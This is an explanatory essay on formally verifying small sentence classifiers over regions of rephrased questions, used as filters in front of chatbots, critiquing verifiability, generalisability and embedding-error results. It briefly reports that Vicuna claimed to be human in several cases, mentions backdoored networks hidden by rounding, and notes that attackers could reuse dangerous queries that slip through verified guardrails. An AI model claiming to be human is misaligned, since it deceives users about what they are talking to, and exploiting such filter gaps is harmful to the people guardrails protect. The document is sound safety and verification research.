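These volumes make the boxes seem smaller than they are. The smallest box around all the robot dataset's training sentences has a volume of 6.14 × 10⁻⁵, the same as a hypercube with sides of about 0.72. A box with ε = 0.05 is therefore about one-seventh as wide as the whole dataset in a typical direction. Yet all the boxes of this size together fill only about 5 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of the dataset's box.

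Regions built from word-level changes have an average volume of 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰, almost the same as the ε = 0.05 boxes. Casadio and colleagues use this match to argue that the semantic regions do better because of their shape as well as their size. But an average of volumes in 30 dimensions depends almost entirely on the largest regions, which weakens this argument. A single region with sides of 0.13 would account for the whole average even if all the others had no volume. A typical semantic region may therefore be much smaller than the ε-box, and smaller regions are easier to verify. Comparing median volumes would help settle this.

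### Provable regions and useful regions

Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier finds a proof. It can be very high for regions that contain nothing of interest, so Casadio and colleagues introduced a second measure, generalisability. To measure it, they generated varied sentences (144,500 for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical ones) and counted how many had vectors inside at least one region.

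The table shows results for a classifier trained without robust training. The verifier is ERAN, which propagates bounds through the network and sometimes fails to reach a result. The last region for each dataset is a single box around all the positive sentences, shrunk until it contains no negative ones.

| Dataset | Regions | Average volume | Verifiability | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
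| Robot | ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot | ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0% | 38.47% |
| Robot | Word-level changes | 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Robot | One shrunken box | 7.55 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0% | 50.91% |
| Medical | ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical | ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical | Polyjuice rephrasings | 2.01 × 10⁻²⁸ | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| Medical | One shrunken box | 2.60 × 10⁻⁹ | 0% | 37.13% |

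(The paper's text mentions 48% for the ε = 0.05 boxes, but its tables give the figures shown here.)

On the medical data, the verifier proved nearly all of the tiny boxes, but they contained only 10 of the 11,209 varied sentences. Someone who looked only at verifiability would choose these boxes and get proofs that are correct but cover almost none of the varied sentences. The larger boxes contain many more sentences, but the verifier can prove few or none of those boxes.

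Semantic regions do better on both measures than ε-boxes of similar average volume. For the medical queries, verifiability rises from 5% to 50%, while generalisability differs by only 28 sentences out of 11,209. For the robot questions, generalisability rises by nine percentage points, but the verifier still proves fewer than 2% of regions.

These generalisability figures count every region, including those the verifier could not prove. A sentence inside an unproved region has no guarantee, so proofs cover a smaller share of the sentences. If the proofs for the robot questions were spread evenly across the sentences, they would cover about 1.7% with the tiny boxes (88.67% of 1.95%) and 0.9% with the word-level regions (1.80% of 47.67%). By this rough estimate, the semantic regions gave less protection than the tiny boxes. Their advantage appears only with a better verifier and a different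 way of training.

### A more precise verifier and training on the regions

Marabou is a complete verifier, so given enough time it finds either a proof or a counterexample. The next table shows how much this matters for the robot dataset's word-level regions and compares several ways of training the classifier.

| Training | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.80% | 11.69% |
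| Word-level variations added to the data | 0.24% | 11.30% |
| Attacks inside ε = 0.05 boxes | 10.16% | 41.93% |
| Attacks inside character-level regions | 8.97% | 41.93% |
| Attacks inside word-level regions | 10.75% | 45.12% |

With both improvements, verifiability rises from 1.80% to 45.12%. The regions are unchanged, so generalisability stays at 47.67%, and the rough estimate of the share of sentences with a guarantee rises to about 21%. For the tiny boxes, that estimate could never exceed 1.95%, even with a perfect verifier. Test accuracy falls slightly, from 93.57% to 92.37%.

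Using attacks during training helped far more than adding examples. An attack searches the whole box for the worst point it can find, which is closer to what a verifier checks than training on a few more points. Casadio and colleagues write that adding variations to the data reduced verifiability, and it did so sharply for the medical queries. The robot results are more mixed. With Marabou, adding character-level variations raised verifiability for seven of the eight kinds of region tested.

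They also conclude that knowledge of which sentences are similar was the key to successful training, but the evidence for this is weaker. Training on plain ε-boxes, which uses no such knowledge, achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement in the Marabou column. The medical data support the conclusion better. Marabou proved 82.24% of the regions built from Polyjuice rephrasings when the network was trained on those regions, and 66.22% when it was trained on ε-boxes. But ERAN reversed the ranking, proving 57.36% and 59.76% respectively. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on regions of about the right size, and some from training on regions of the right shape.

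Training was not enough when the regions were much too large. Casadio and colleagues also grouped the positive sentences into 50 to 250 clusters and drew a box around each. ERAN verified at most 6% of these boxes for any classifier trained on large regions, and usually none.

Verifiability can also rise because a classifier labels too many inputs positive. Every region belongs to the positive class, so a classifier that labelled every input positive would pass every query. Precision, the share of positive labels that are correct, helps detect this. In a later experiment on the robot questions, the researchers built each region from up to 16 variations of all three kinds, including Vicuna's rephrasings. Training on these regions increased the share of varied test questions that the classifier recognised from 71.86% to 94.66%, but precision on the original test questions fell from 95.68% to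 84.97%.

That may be acceptable for a filter that mustn't miss a question about identity. But with a larger encoder of 2.7 billion parameters, precision fell to 60.18%. The dataset is evenly split between the two classes, so always answering "yes" would give a precision of about 50%.

The larger encoders also made verification harder. Without robust training, Marabou verified 2.56% of the robot regions with Sentence-BERT and about 0.35% with each of two GPT-based encoders. Casadio and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the regions, since the GPT-based ones have 10⁵² to 10⁵⁵ times the volume. If the vectors again have 30 coordinates, the regions' sides are only 54 to 68 times as long. An encoder that produced longer vectors would also increase the volumes, so volumes can be compared fairly only between regions from the same encoder.

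### Other shapes

For the medical queries, Casadio and colleagues used the same sentences and the same classifier, trained on the Polyjuice regions, but varied the verifier and the shape of the regions. A zonotope is a shape with parallel opposite faces that can lean in many directions, so it can fit a slanted group of points more closely than a box can.

| Verifier | Shape | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
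| α,β-CROWN | Rotated box | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Rotated box | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Rotated box | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotope | 55.73% |
| CORA | Rotated box | 29.10% |

The two CORA results are the only direct comparison of shapes, and the zonotopes nearly doubled the number of proofs. The zonotopes may contain fewer new sentences than the boxes, which the comparison doesn't measure. The choice of verifier mattered even more. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say Marabou proves more than α,β-CROWN, but here it proved less. Both can in principle settle every query, so the difference probably comes from time limits.

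Casadio and colleagues describe the convex hull as the ideal shape, the smallest region that contains all the points and every straight line between them. They reject it because the time needed to construct it grows roughly as p¹⁵ for p points in 30 dimensions. For a handful of points, a verifier could avoid constructing the hull. Every vector in the hull is a weighted average of the original vectors, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1, so the verifier could take the seven weights as its inputs and compute the average in an extra linear layer, like the layers that represent changes in brightness. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) uses a related idea, representing letter and synonym replacements by a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle.

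However, the hull would be a poor choice for sentences. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so their hull has no volume in a 30-dimensional space, and the vector of an eighth way to ask the question would almost certainly lie outside it. A tighter shape therefore isn't automatically better. New sentences fall inside a box because it is larger than its examples require, but the same extra space contains most of the meaningless vectors.

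### Testing a region on the changes that built it

The generalisability figures depend on what counts as a new sentence. For the robot dataset, the test sentences came from 11 kinds of change, five to letters and six to words. The word-level regions came from the same six kinds of word change, applied to the same questions. The program chooses where to make some of these changes at random, but a short question has few places to change. Deleting one word from "Are you a robot?" can produce only four results, so a test set made with four such deletions will often repeat a sentence that helped to build the region.

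This overlap could explain the nine-point advantage of the word-level regions over the ε-boxes. If the 11 kinds were equally common, word changes would make up 55% of the test, so a region could score 47.67% without containing any sentences with typing errors. The ε-boxes did not benefit from the overlap, since the researchers built them without looking at any variations.

The robot test also left out complete rephrasings. It measured whether regions contain questions with typing errors and small grammatical changes, not whether a region around "Are you a robot?" contains "Am I speaking with a person?" Cases like the second question led Casadio and colleagues to work with sentence encoders. The medical test did include Polyjuice rephrasings, and its semantic regions contained almost exactly as many test sentences as the ε-boxes.

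The experiment with up to 16 variations per sentence has a more serious version of this problem. Here, the researchers counted only sentences inside verified regions, which is the more useful number. The results, all from Marabou and Sentence-BERT, were:

| Dataset | Training | Verifiability | Generalisability, verified regions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Ordinary | 2.56% | 2.85% |
| Robot | On the regions | 15.92% | 19.00% |
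| Medical | Ordinary | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| Medical | On the regions | 70.61% | 70.05% |

The two percentages are close in every row because of the method. The paper describes the test sentences and the sentences used to build the regions in the same way, as up to 16 variations of each positive sentence. If they are the same sentences, each one lies inside its own region by construction, so when the verifier proves 70% of the regions, about 70% of the sentences must have a guarantee. Only sentences that fall inside another sentence's verified region would be evidence of wider coverage, and they may explain the extra three points for the robot questions after training.

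A stricter test would keep the two sets apart. Researchers could build the regions from changes to letters and words, then test them on rephrasings. They could also count how many of the dataset's own test questions fall inside regions built from the training questions. Questions that people wrote independently would be the most convincing test, because the chatbot will have to answer questions from people. Even then, a variation might have changed the original sentence's meaning, as the next section discusses.

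### The competition's text benchmark

In 2024, the same group contributed a text benchmark called safeNLP to the verification competition, and it was still in the main track in 2026. It has 1,080 boxes in 30 dimensions, built from letter changes, word changes and Vicuna's rephrasings. Each of the two datasets has one small classifier, trained with attacks inside such boxes. Verifiers have 20 seconds per box.

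In the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which came second overall, both decided every box, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in the other 662. So 39% of these boxes can be proved for these classifiers, and a better verifier can't raise that figure. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on this benchmark for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and nnenum received 54, so important results are worth checking with a second verifier.

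The 662 counterexamples are difficult to use because each is a vector of 30 numbers with no sentence attached. This makes it hard to tell whether a user could type something that produces the vector, in which case the classifier needs more training, or whether no sentence corresponds to it, in which case the region needs a better shape.

### Filters in front of a language model

Casadio and colleagues don't expect verifiers to catch up with large language models. By their account, the best verifier handles networks with tens of millions of parameters, while language models have billions. They propose verifying a small classifier and placing it in front of the large model. If the classifier recognises a question about identity or a request for medical advice, a simple rule-based program answers and the language model never receives the query.

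They also tested whether a language model could do this job itself, by instructing Vicuna to give a fixed reply to any question about what it is. Vicuna recognised 58% of such questions, and in at least five cases it said it was human. They used a 13-billion-parameter version from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

The proposed filter uses both the classifier and the verified regions while the system is running, so it is unclear what the proof adds. A program can check almost instantly whether a query's vector lies in one of a few thousand boxes. If it does, the program could redirect the query without running the classifier, and no proof would be necessary. It could even use the boxes that failed verification. The proof is more useful when the classifier has to work alone, or when developers retrain it often and want to verify every new version on the same regions.

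*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) presents the first formal safety analysis of guardrail classifiers, the networks that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. It fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the classifier's internal vectors for harmful content, instead of drawing a box around each sentence, and bases its certificates on the result. This method requires no change to the classifier and tracks where harmful examples cluster, though a new kind of harmful request could still fall outside those clusters.

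*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses a language model to rephrase an answer in several ways, has a second model discard rephrasings that change the meaning, and measures how much a guardrail model's safety score varies across the rest. It then trains the guardrail to score them consistently. The method tests only the sentences it generates and proves nothing about any others. But a person can read every failure it finds, and it works on guardrails far too large for a verifier.

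## Sentences: testing whether a region holds only what it should

A region built around a question and its rephrasings depends on two assumptions, which Casadio and colleagues state. The encoder must place sentences with similar meanings close together and other sentences far away, and the program that varies a question must keep its meaning, or at least its class. If either assumption fails, the region can contain sentences with a different correct answer. The verifier can't detect this because it receives only the limits of a box.

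### How the assumptions fail

Vicuna's rephrasings of medical queries show several kinds of failure. It turned "Where did my period go??" into "I seem to have misplaced my period" and "Hair loss!" into "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!" When a user asked about headaches after eating too little, some rephrasings mentioned low blood sugar, which the user had not.

These are poor rephrasings, but most would still count as medical queries because the class is so broad. Rephrasing can more easily move a question about identity out of its class. One question in the robot data starts "if a computer can feel emotions" and asks "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" A variation reads "if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person". This replaces "you" with "it", so the question is no longer about the chatbot.

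Simple rules for changing sentences can fail too. Adding "no" to "pain when straightening knee" makes it unclear whether the query is still medical, so Casadio and colleagues did not use negation on the medical data but kept it for the robot data, where "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about identity. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes a word swap that replaces "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which turns a negative opinion into a positive one and so reverses the right answer.

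The encoder can fail even when every rephrasing is good. Casadio and colleagues found "You a chump", a variation of "Are you a chump?", inside a region for questions about identity. The sentence has the same form as "You a robot", and the encoder may have given that form more weight than the noun. The region's shape may also be a cause. In 30 dimensions, the corner of a hypercube is about 5.5 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is, so a sentence can lie inside the hypercube without being close to the question the hypercube was built around.

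### Asking people

The most direct check on the rephrasings is to have people read them. Casadio and colleagues selected 290 pairs of an original sentence and a variation, 160 from the robot data and 130 from the medical data. They took ten examples of each kind of letter or word change and 50 Vicuna rephrasings from each dataset. Two annotators rated every pair on whether the meaning was the same (from 1 to 4), whether the new sentence was grammatical (from 1 to 3), and whether the positive label was still correct. The table shows their answers about the label.

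| Variations | Annotator 1: yes / no / unsure | Annotator 2: yes / no / unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, letter and word changes | 88% / 1% / 11% | 85% / 5% / 10% |
| Robot, Vicuna | 78% / 20% / 2% | 70% / 24% / 6% |
| Medical, letter and word changes | 90% / 0% / 10% | 97.5% / 0% / 2.5% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 88% / 4% / 8% | 74% / 0% / 26% |

Each annotator judged that at least one in five Vicuna rephrasings of the robot questions had the wrong label. They rejected at most 5% of the letter and word changes in the same dataset, so ambiguity in the original questions doesn't explain the result, even though a fifth of the positive ones were ambiguous.

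A small error rate per sentence becomes a large one per region. The robot data average just over four Vicuna rephrasings per question. If each had a 20% chance of leaving the class, independently, about 60% of the regions would include at least one sentence outside the class. The true share is probably lower, since failures may cluster around questions that are hard to rephrase, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

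The annotators often disagreed about individual sentences. Casadio and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two people give identical ratings and close to 0 when one person's ratings don't predict the other's. Agreement was moderate for meaning but below a satisfactory level for grammar (0.43) and the label (0.29). Part of the disagreement about grammar arose because only one annotator counted spelling mistakes as bad grammar.

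The figure of 0.29 may exaggerate the disagreement about labels. The form coded "yes" as 1, "no" as 2 and "unsure" as 3. If the calculation treated these codes as quantities, it counted "yes" against "unsure" as a larger disagreement than "yes" against "no". Even so, two annotators who accept similar shares of the sentences but disagree on which ones can't provide a reliable list of sentences to remove. A third annotator and a written rule for borderline questions would help.

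The wording of the question matters as well. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people may call two sentences "similar" because only a few words differ, and recommends asking whether the change preserved the meaning. Casadio and colleagues did ask about meaning, but both annotators gave the question about a computer's feelings a high score for meaning and rejected its label. The label matters more for an input region, because the property requires only that every sentence in it belong to the class. *TCAB* tested only the label, by having five workers rate the sentiment or toxicity of each of 5,581 altered texts without seeing the original.

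Results from different studies are hard to compare. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), a paraphrasing model kept the right label in every case people checked. After further training to fool a classifier, the model kept the right label in only 59% of cases, and a competing attack in 50%. The paper notes that such rates also depend on the instructions, the dataset and how strict the annotators are, and that no standard settings exist. The 70% to 78% for Vicuna's robot questions is therefore cause for concern about these regions, but not a general error rate for language models.

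### Filtering by the encoder's own distances

People can't read every variation in a large dataset, so Casadio and colleagues also tried an automatic filter. The cosine similarity of two vectors v and w is

(v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖),

the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter keeps a variation if its similarity to the original is above 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 53°. The table shows the share of variations of positive sentences that it kept with each encoder.

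| Variations | Sentence-BERT | GPT-based, 1.3 billion parameters | GPT-based, 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, letter changes | 87.84% | 98.06% | 98.05% |
| Robot, word changes | 99.24% | 98.75% | 98.69% |
| Robot, Vicuna | 67.00% | 79.17% | 82.01% |
| Medical, letter changes | 96.12% | 99.37% | 99.29% |
| Medical, word changes | 99.56% | 99.58% | 99.71% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 92.07% | 90.71% | 92.65% |

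The filter removed the most sentences from Vicuna's robot questions, the group with the most wrong labels. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the filter removed the right sentences. Annotators had already rated 100 Vicuna rephrasings, so Casadio and colleagues could have tested this directly with little extra work by reporting how many of the rejected ones scored below 0.6.

The share of sentences kept also depends on the encoder. For Vicuna's robot questions, it ranges from 67% to 82%, so at least 15% of these sentences pass with one encoder and fail with another, although their meaning is the same. A threshold of 0.6 may be stricter for one encoder than for another.

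Using an encoder's distances to judge the rephrasings is also circular, because those distances are reliable only if the first assumption holds. If an encoder places "Am I speaking with a person?" far from "Are you a robot?", the filter discards a good rephrasing along with the evidence that the encoder has failed. If the encoder places a sentence from the wrong class close to the original, the filter keeps it. Filtering with a different encoder from the deployed system's would reduce this problem, although two encoders trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

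All three encoders kept only about 12.5% of the word changes for the negative robot sentences, compared with about 99% for the positive ones. This looks like a data-processing error, because deleting or repeating a word is unlikely to affect the two classes so differently. The negative set is 31 sentences short of a full set, so a program that matched variations to originals by their position in a list would have mismatched every pair after the first gap. This explanation is only a guess. The suspected mistake doesn't affect the embedding errors reported below, which use the unfiltered negative sentences.

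### Counting shared words

ROUGE-N, a standard score for comparing texts, counts the sequences of N words that two sentences share, so it needs no encoder. Precision is this count divided by the number of sequences in the new sentence, and recall is the count divided by the number in the original. A sentence from the wrong class can score much higher than a correct rephrasing. If the original is "Are you a robot?", the wrong-class sentence "Are you a chump?" shares three of its four words with the original, so its precision and recall for single words are both 0.75. The correct rephrasing "Am I speaking with a person?" shares only "a", so its precision is 0.17 and its recall is 0.25.

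Word overlap therefore measures how much the wording varies, not whether a rephrasing is valid, and Casadio and colleagues don't treat a low score as a fault. They use the scores to suggest what the cosine filter removes, such as sentences that copy a long passage and add invented content. But the published scores are inconsistent. With Sentence-BERT, the filter kept 92% of the medical rephrasings, with an average single-word recall of 0.553. Even if the other 8% shared no words with their originals, the average before filtering would be about 0.51, but the paper gives 0.230. The scores before and after filtering can't be averages over the same set of sentences, so they are weak evidence about the filter.

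### Embedding error

Embedding error tests the finished regions rather than the sentences used to build them. Given l regions for one class and a set V of vectors from sentences known to belong to another class, the embedding error is the fraction of the l regions that contain at least one member of V.

Suppose there are four regions in two dimensions and five sentences from the wrong class, whose vectors are (0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4), (0.4, 0.8), (0.7, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.2).

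| Region | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Wrong-class vectors inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.5 | (0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4) |
| B | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | none |
| C | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.9 | none |
| D | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.7 to 0.9 | none |

One of the four regions contains a wrong-class vector, so the embedding error is 25%. Two of the five sentences (40%) lie inside a region, and Casadio and colleagues report this share separately as false positives. Testing more sentences can raise the embedding error but never lower it. For example, a sixth sentence with the vector (0.7, 0.2) would lie in region B and raise the error to 50%.

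For the real test, V came from 40,270 variations of the negative sentences for the robot data and 12,709 for the medical data. These are the results with Sentence-BERT and the Marabou verifier. "Filtered" means the researchers applied the cosine filter before building the regions.

| Dataset | Training | Regions | Verifiability | Generalisability | Regions with a wrong-class sentence | Wrong-class sentences inside |
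|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Ordinary | Filtered | 2.56% | 2.85% | 1 of 3,400 | 27 |
| Robot | On the regions | Unfiltered | 15.92% | 19.00% | 1 of 3,400 | 72 |
| Robot | On the regions | Filtered | 21.89% | 21.65% | 3 of 3,400 | 101 |
| Medical | Ordinary | Filtered | 58.71% | 58.82% | 0 of 989 | 0 |
| Medical | On the regions | Unfiltered | 70.61% | 70.05% | 0 of 989 | 0 |
| Medical | On the regions | Filtered | 73.47% | 70.60% | 0 of 989 | 0 |

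The GPT-based encoders gave at most two such regions on the robot data and none on the medical data. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem is real but not severe, since the worst result is 0.09%.

That percentage understates the problem. The first and third rows use the same filtered regions, so if the count of regions with a wrong-class sentence covered every region, it would be the same for both networks. It differs, so the researchers apparently counted only verified regions but divided by all 3,400. Dividing by the number of verified regions gives 1.1% for the first row (1 of about 87) and 0.4% for the third (3 of about 744). These rates are still low, but they are the relevant ones for someone who relies on the verified regions.

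Counting only verified regions also misses some that contain a wrong-class sentence. If the network classifies that sentence correctly, the region fails verification and isn't counted. Training on the regions makes such a region easier to verify, which may be why the count for the filtered regions rose from one to three. Counting the wrong-class sentences in all 3,400 regions would be a better test of the regions themselves, and it wouldn't need a verifier.

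The largest omission is that embedding error does not directly test the rephrasings of positive sentences. Casadio and colleagues present it as a test of both assumptions, but V contains only variations of negative sentences. A Vicuna rephrasing that no longer asks about identity keeps the positive label of its original, and if it lies in a verified region, it counts as a success towards generalisability. It raises the embedding error only if it stretches the region far enough to include a variation of some negative sentence. The 0.09% embedding error is therefore compatible with annotators rejecting a fifth of Vicuna's rephrasings of positive sentences.

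Some of the errors may come from wrong labels in the dataset. The negative examples in the robot data include "are robot you you a", which is almost a reordering of "Are you a robot?" Casadio and colleagues list the question about a computer's feelings among the negative originals whose variations fell inside verified regions, although it asks whether "you" are a computer or a human. If that label is wrong, the network may have been right to treat the original as a question about identity.

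### What a result of zero means

In the medical data, none of the 12,709 sentences tried lies in a verified region. If they were independent random samples, one could be 95% confident that less than 0.024% of similar sentences lie in one. But they are variations of only about 1,050 original sentences, so a safer limit, based on the originals, is about 0.3%. Both limits apply only to sentences like those in the dataset.

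Neither limit shows that the regions contain no wrong-class sentences. A region fails if it contains even one, and that sentence may be too unusual to appear in a random sample. A better search would start from the positive sentences and change them as little as possible until people agreed that the class was different. For example, "Where did my keys go??" is an obvious sentence to test against the region for "Where did my period go??" Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand in much the same way. Polyjuice could help produce such sentences because its designers built it to generate counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a sentence that need not keep its meaning. For the same reason, people need to check the regions built from Polyjuice's output separately, as the annotators rated only Vicuna's rephrasings.

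A verified region can contain a sentence of the wrong class even when the proof is correct, because the proof shows only that the network gives every vector in the region the same label. The query contains no information about whether that label is right for "You a chump".

### When the error matters

The seriousness of an embedding error depends on what the filter does with a positive answer. The filter that Casadio and colleagues propose sends the queries it flags to a rule-based program, so if "You a liar" falls in a verified region, the chatbot replies that it is an AI system, which is at worst annoying. The dangerous case for this filter is when a real question about identity falls outside every region and the network misses it, so generalisability is the more important measure here.

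The priorities are reversed if the verified regions are meant to contain only safe queries, which go straight to the language model. The filter is then proven to let through any dangerous query that falls inside a region. If a service receives a million dangerous queries and 0.25% of them, the highest share in the robot experiment, fall inside verified regions, the filter will let 2,500 through. Attackers also have a reason to look for these queries, and they can reuse any they find. Testing randomly chosen variations is weak protection against a deliberate attacker, so this kind of filter needs the more deliberate search.

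Casadio and colleagues point out that developers could remove the few bad regions. This works if the system uses the regions to recognise queries, but it doesn't change the classifier, which will still give the positive label to any wrong-class sentence whose vector lies in one of those regions. To fix the classifier, developers would have to correct the region, retrain the classifier and verify it again.

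### Later uses

The safeNLP benchmark in the verification competition uses regions of this kind. Ladner and colleagues describe the changes behind it as "meaning-preserving", but for each query a verifier checks only whether every vector in a box gets the positive label. This is enough to compare verifiers. However, some of the boxes come from Vicuna's rephrasings, so a tool that verifies more boxes doesn't necessarily provide more useful guarantees about a chatbot.

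*Beyond Red-Teaming* applies a stricter version of these tests to classifiers that detect toxic prompts. Besides Gaussian distributions, it tries boxes around the classifier's internal vectors, using either one box for all harmful prompts or one per cluster. The researchers built the boxes from 9,900 harmful prompts and tested them on 100 other harmful prompts and 100 benign ones. Recall, the share of new harmful prompts inside the boxes, corresponds to generalisability. Precision resembles embedding error but counts sentences instead of regions. Because the test prompts weren't used to build the boxes, a box can't score well just by containing the examples it was built from.

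The results were much worse than 0.09%. For a classifier based on GPT-2, a single box had a recall of 83% and a precision of 56%. Under the usual definition of precision, about 65 of the 100 benign prompts were inside the box, but the paper describes precision as the share of benign prompts correctly left out, which would put 44 inside. For a classifier based on Llama, precision was 89%, but the box contained only 23% of the new harmful prompts.

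None of the boxes passed verification for any of the three classifiers tested. The counterexamples are vectors that nobody can turn back into text, so the researchers ran the classifiers on the prompts used to build the boxes. Some supposedly harmful prompts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds for blocking them, so empty space in the boxes does not fully explain the failures. A successful proof for the GPT-2 box, however, would have guaranteed that the classifier wrongly blocks roughly half of the benign test prompts.

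## Judging what a proof over an input region establishes

A successful verification result proves something about vectors and one network file, but the requirement concerns a road, a runway or a conversation. The verifier doesn't examine most of the steps between the two, so the reviewer has to find out what supports each step. The support may be a proof, a test on some examples, a measurement of how often something goes wrong, or only a developer's assertion.

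### From the road to the running program

The car controller is close to a best case because its mathematics is complete. Even so, proofs typically support only three of the seven steps below.

| Step | What has to be true | Typical support |
|---|---|---|
| Road to sensor | Each reading is within 0.25 metres of the car's true position | Measurement |
| Sensor to input vector | The car's software scales readings with the formula in the specification | Assertion, sometimes tests |
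| Requirement to input region | Every permitted pair of readings has its vector in the region | Proof |
| Input region to output | The network in the file gives an acceptable output for every vector in the region | Proof |
| Trained network to network file | Converting the network did not change what it computes | Tests |
| Network file to running program | The program on the car computes what the file describes | Tests |
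| Output to the car's path | Any controller with the proven property keeps the car on the road | Proof |

An error in the first step can make the conclusion wrong even when every proof is correct, because one of the proofs' assumptions is false. Suppose the sensor is off by up to 0.3 metres on cold mornings. The terms that added up to just under 3 metres can now reach 1.25 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 3.15 metres, so the car may end up 15 centimetres off the road.

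Measurements rarely support such an assumption fully. As with the stop-sign detector, a test of 3,000 readings that found no larger error would only show that such errors occur in at most about 0.1% of readings. At ten readings a second, that allows up to 36 errors an hour, while the proof assumes none.

For images and sentences, the third step is weaker too. A proof about rotation covers the rotation formula, but the formula's match to a real camera is only asserted. For a chatbot, the evidence that the region contains people's questions comes from samples. If a generator or detector defines the region, the step depends on a second network that nobody has verified.

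### Whether the deployed code uses the declared conversion

When a specification declares a conversion, the compiler works out what follows from it. If the car's software converts readings using (x + 4)/8, the solver's answers establish the property in metres. Neither *Vehicle* nor CAISAR takes that software as an input, so neither checks whether it uses this formula.

Suppose the manufacturer fits a sensor with a wider range, and an engineer changes the scaling in the car's software to (x + 5)/10. A reading of 3 metres now reaches the network as 0.8, which stood for 2.4 metres under the old formula, so the controller responds as if the car were 60 centimetres closer to the centre line. *Vehicle*'s proof cache would not detect the change, because the files that Daggitt and colleagues designed it to track have not changed. Agda would still accept the old proof about the road.

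Developers can avoid keeping two copies of the formula. They could deploy a network with the scaling built in, like the ones CAISAR constructs for its verifiers, so that the car's software sends it raw readings. They could also generate the scaling code from the specification. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that generating code from a formal specification is much easier than checking whether existing code satisfies it.

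Ordinary program verification offers another route. Cordeiro and colleagues propose that every component should have a formal statement of its expected behaviour, and note that industry has worked this way on critical software for decades, with tools such as SPARK and Why3. For the car, the statement is that the output equals (x + 4)/8, within a stated rounding error. Proving that a few lines of arithmetic satisfy it should be routine. CAISAR builds on Why3, so it would be a natural place to combine this proof with the one about the network.

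Image preprocessing is harder because it usually depends on large libraries. Different resizing methods, for example, can give very different results. If a row of four pixels with brightness levels 40, 200, 200 and 40 is shrunk to two, averaging each pair gives 120 and 120, while keeping the first pixel of each pair gives 40 and 200. Each pixel differs by 80 levels between the two methods, ten times the change that the usual attack box allows. If the developers built the verified regions with one method and the camera software uses the other, the proof may cover none of the pictures that the network receives.

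A reviewer who has no proof of the preprocessing code can still ask the developers to run the deployed code on chosen readings and compare its output with the specification's formula. For the car, readings of −3.25, 0 and 3.25 metres should give 0.09375, 0.5 and 0.90625. The limits matter most, because code often clips extreme values. If the software clips readings at 3 metres, for example, the last result will be 0.875. The test would expose a missing, doubled or outdated scaling, but three correct results don't prove that the code is right everywhere.

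Cordeiro and colleagues' long-term ideal is a single language for the specification, the network and the surrounding program. Every conversion would then be explicit, and the type checker would reject a mismatch. They acknowledge that the work of relating the two spaces would still have to be done in the conversion functions. Such a language also couldn't establish that the sensor is accurate.

### The network file

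Most verifiers read networks in ONNX, a common file format, so developers must first convert the trained network. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified, with no translation back to the original. A proof about the converted network does not directly establish anything about the original, although most papers assume that the result holds for both.

ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. For example, Cordeiro and colleagues note that its documentation explains convolution, the basic operation of many image networks, in one sentence without a formula. An ONNX working group has begun to define a version for safety-related systems. In the meantime, the simplest precaution is to deploy the file the verifier checked. If that isn't possible, the developers can run the verified and deployed networks on the same inputs, including some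 near the edges of the region, and report the largest difference between their outputs.

Verifiers can also be wrong, and some received penalties for incorrect results in the 2026 competition. Running the network is enough to check a counterexample, but a proof is harder to check. Marabou can therefore produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, while another, written in the theorem prover Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly. Daggitt and colleagues are exploring certificates for *Vehicle* as well, because theorem provers currently rely on *Vehicle*'s report that the network has the property without checking it.

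### Rounding as a separate gap

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but deployed networks round at every step. This mismatch is separate from the embedding gap. The car's region matches its requirement exactly, yet rounding could still invalidate a proof with a very small margin. Exact arithmetic also would not fix a region that leaves out half the ways of asking a question.

The order of operations affects rounding. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost, while subtracting first gives 1. ONNX doesn't fix the order, and parallel hardware may change it from one run to the next. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who searched for floating-point inputs that violate properties proved over real numbers, and Zombori and others, who built networks with backdoors that can't be detected without accounting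 for rounding.

A reviewer can ask whether the proof's margin is larger than the worst rounding error, or whether the verifier modelled the arithmetic the deployed network uses. Some networks use only whole numbers, which avoids several of these problems but requires different verifiers. Daggitt and colleagues consider the general problem open.

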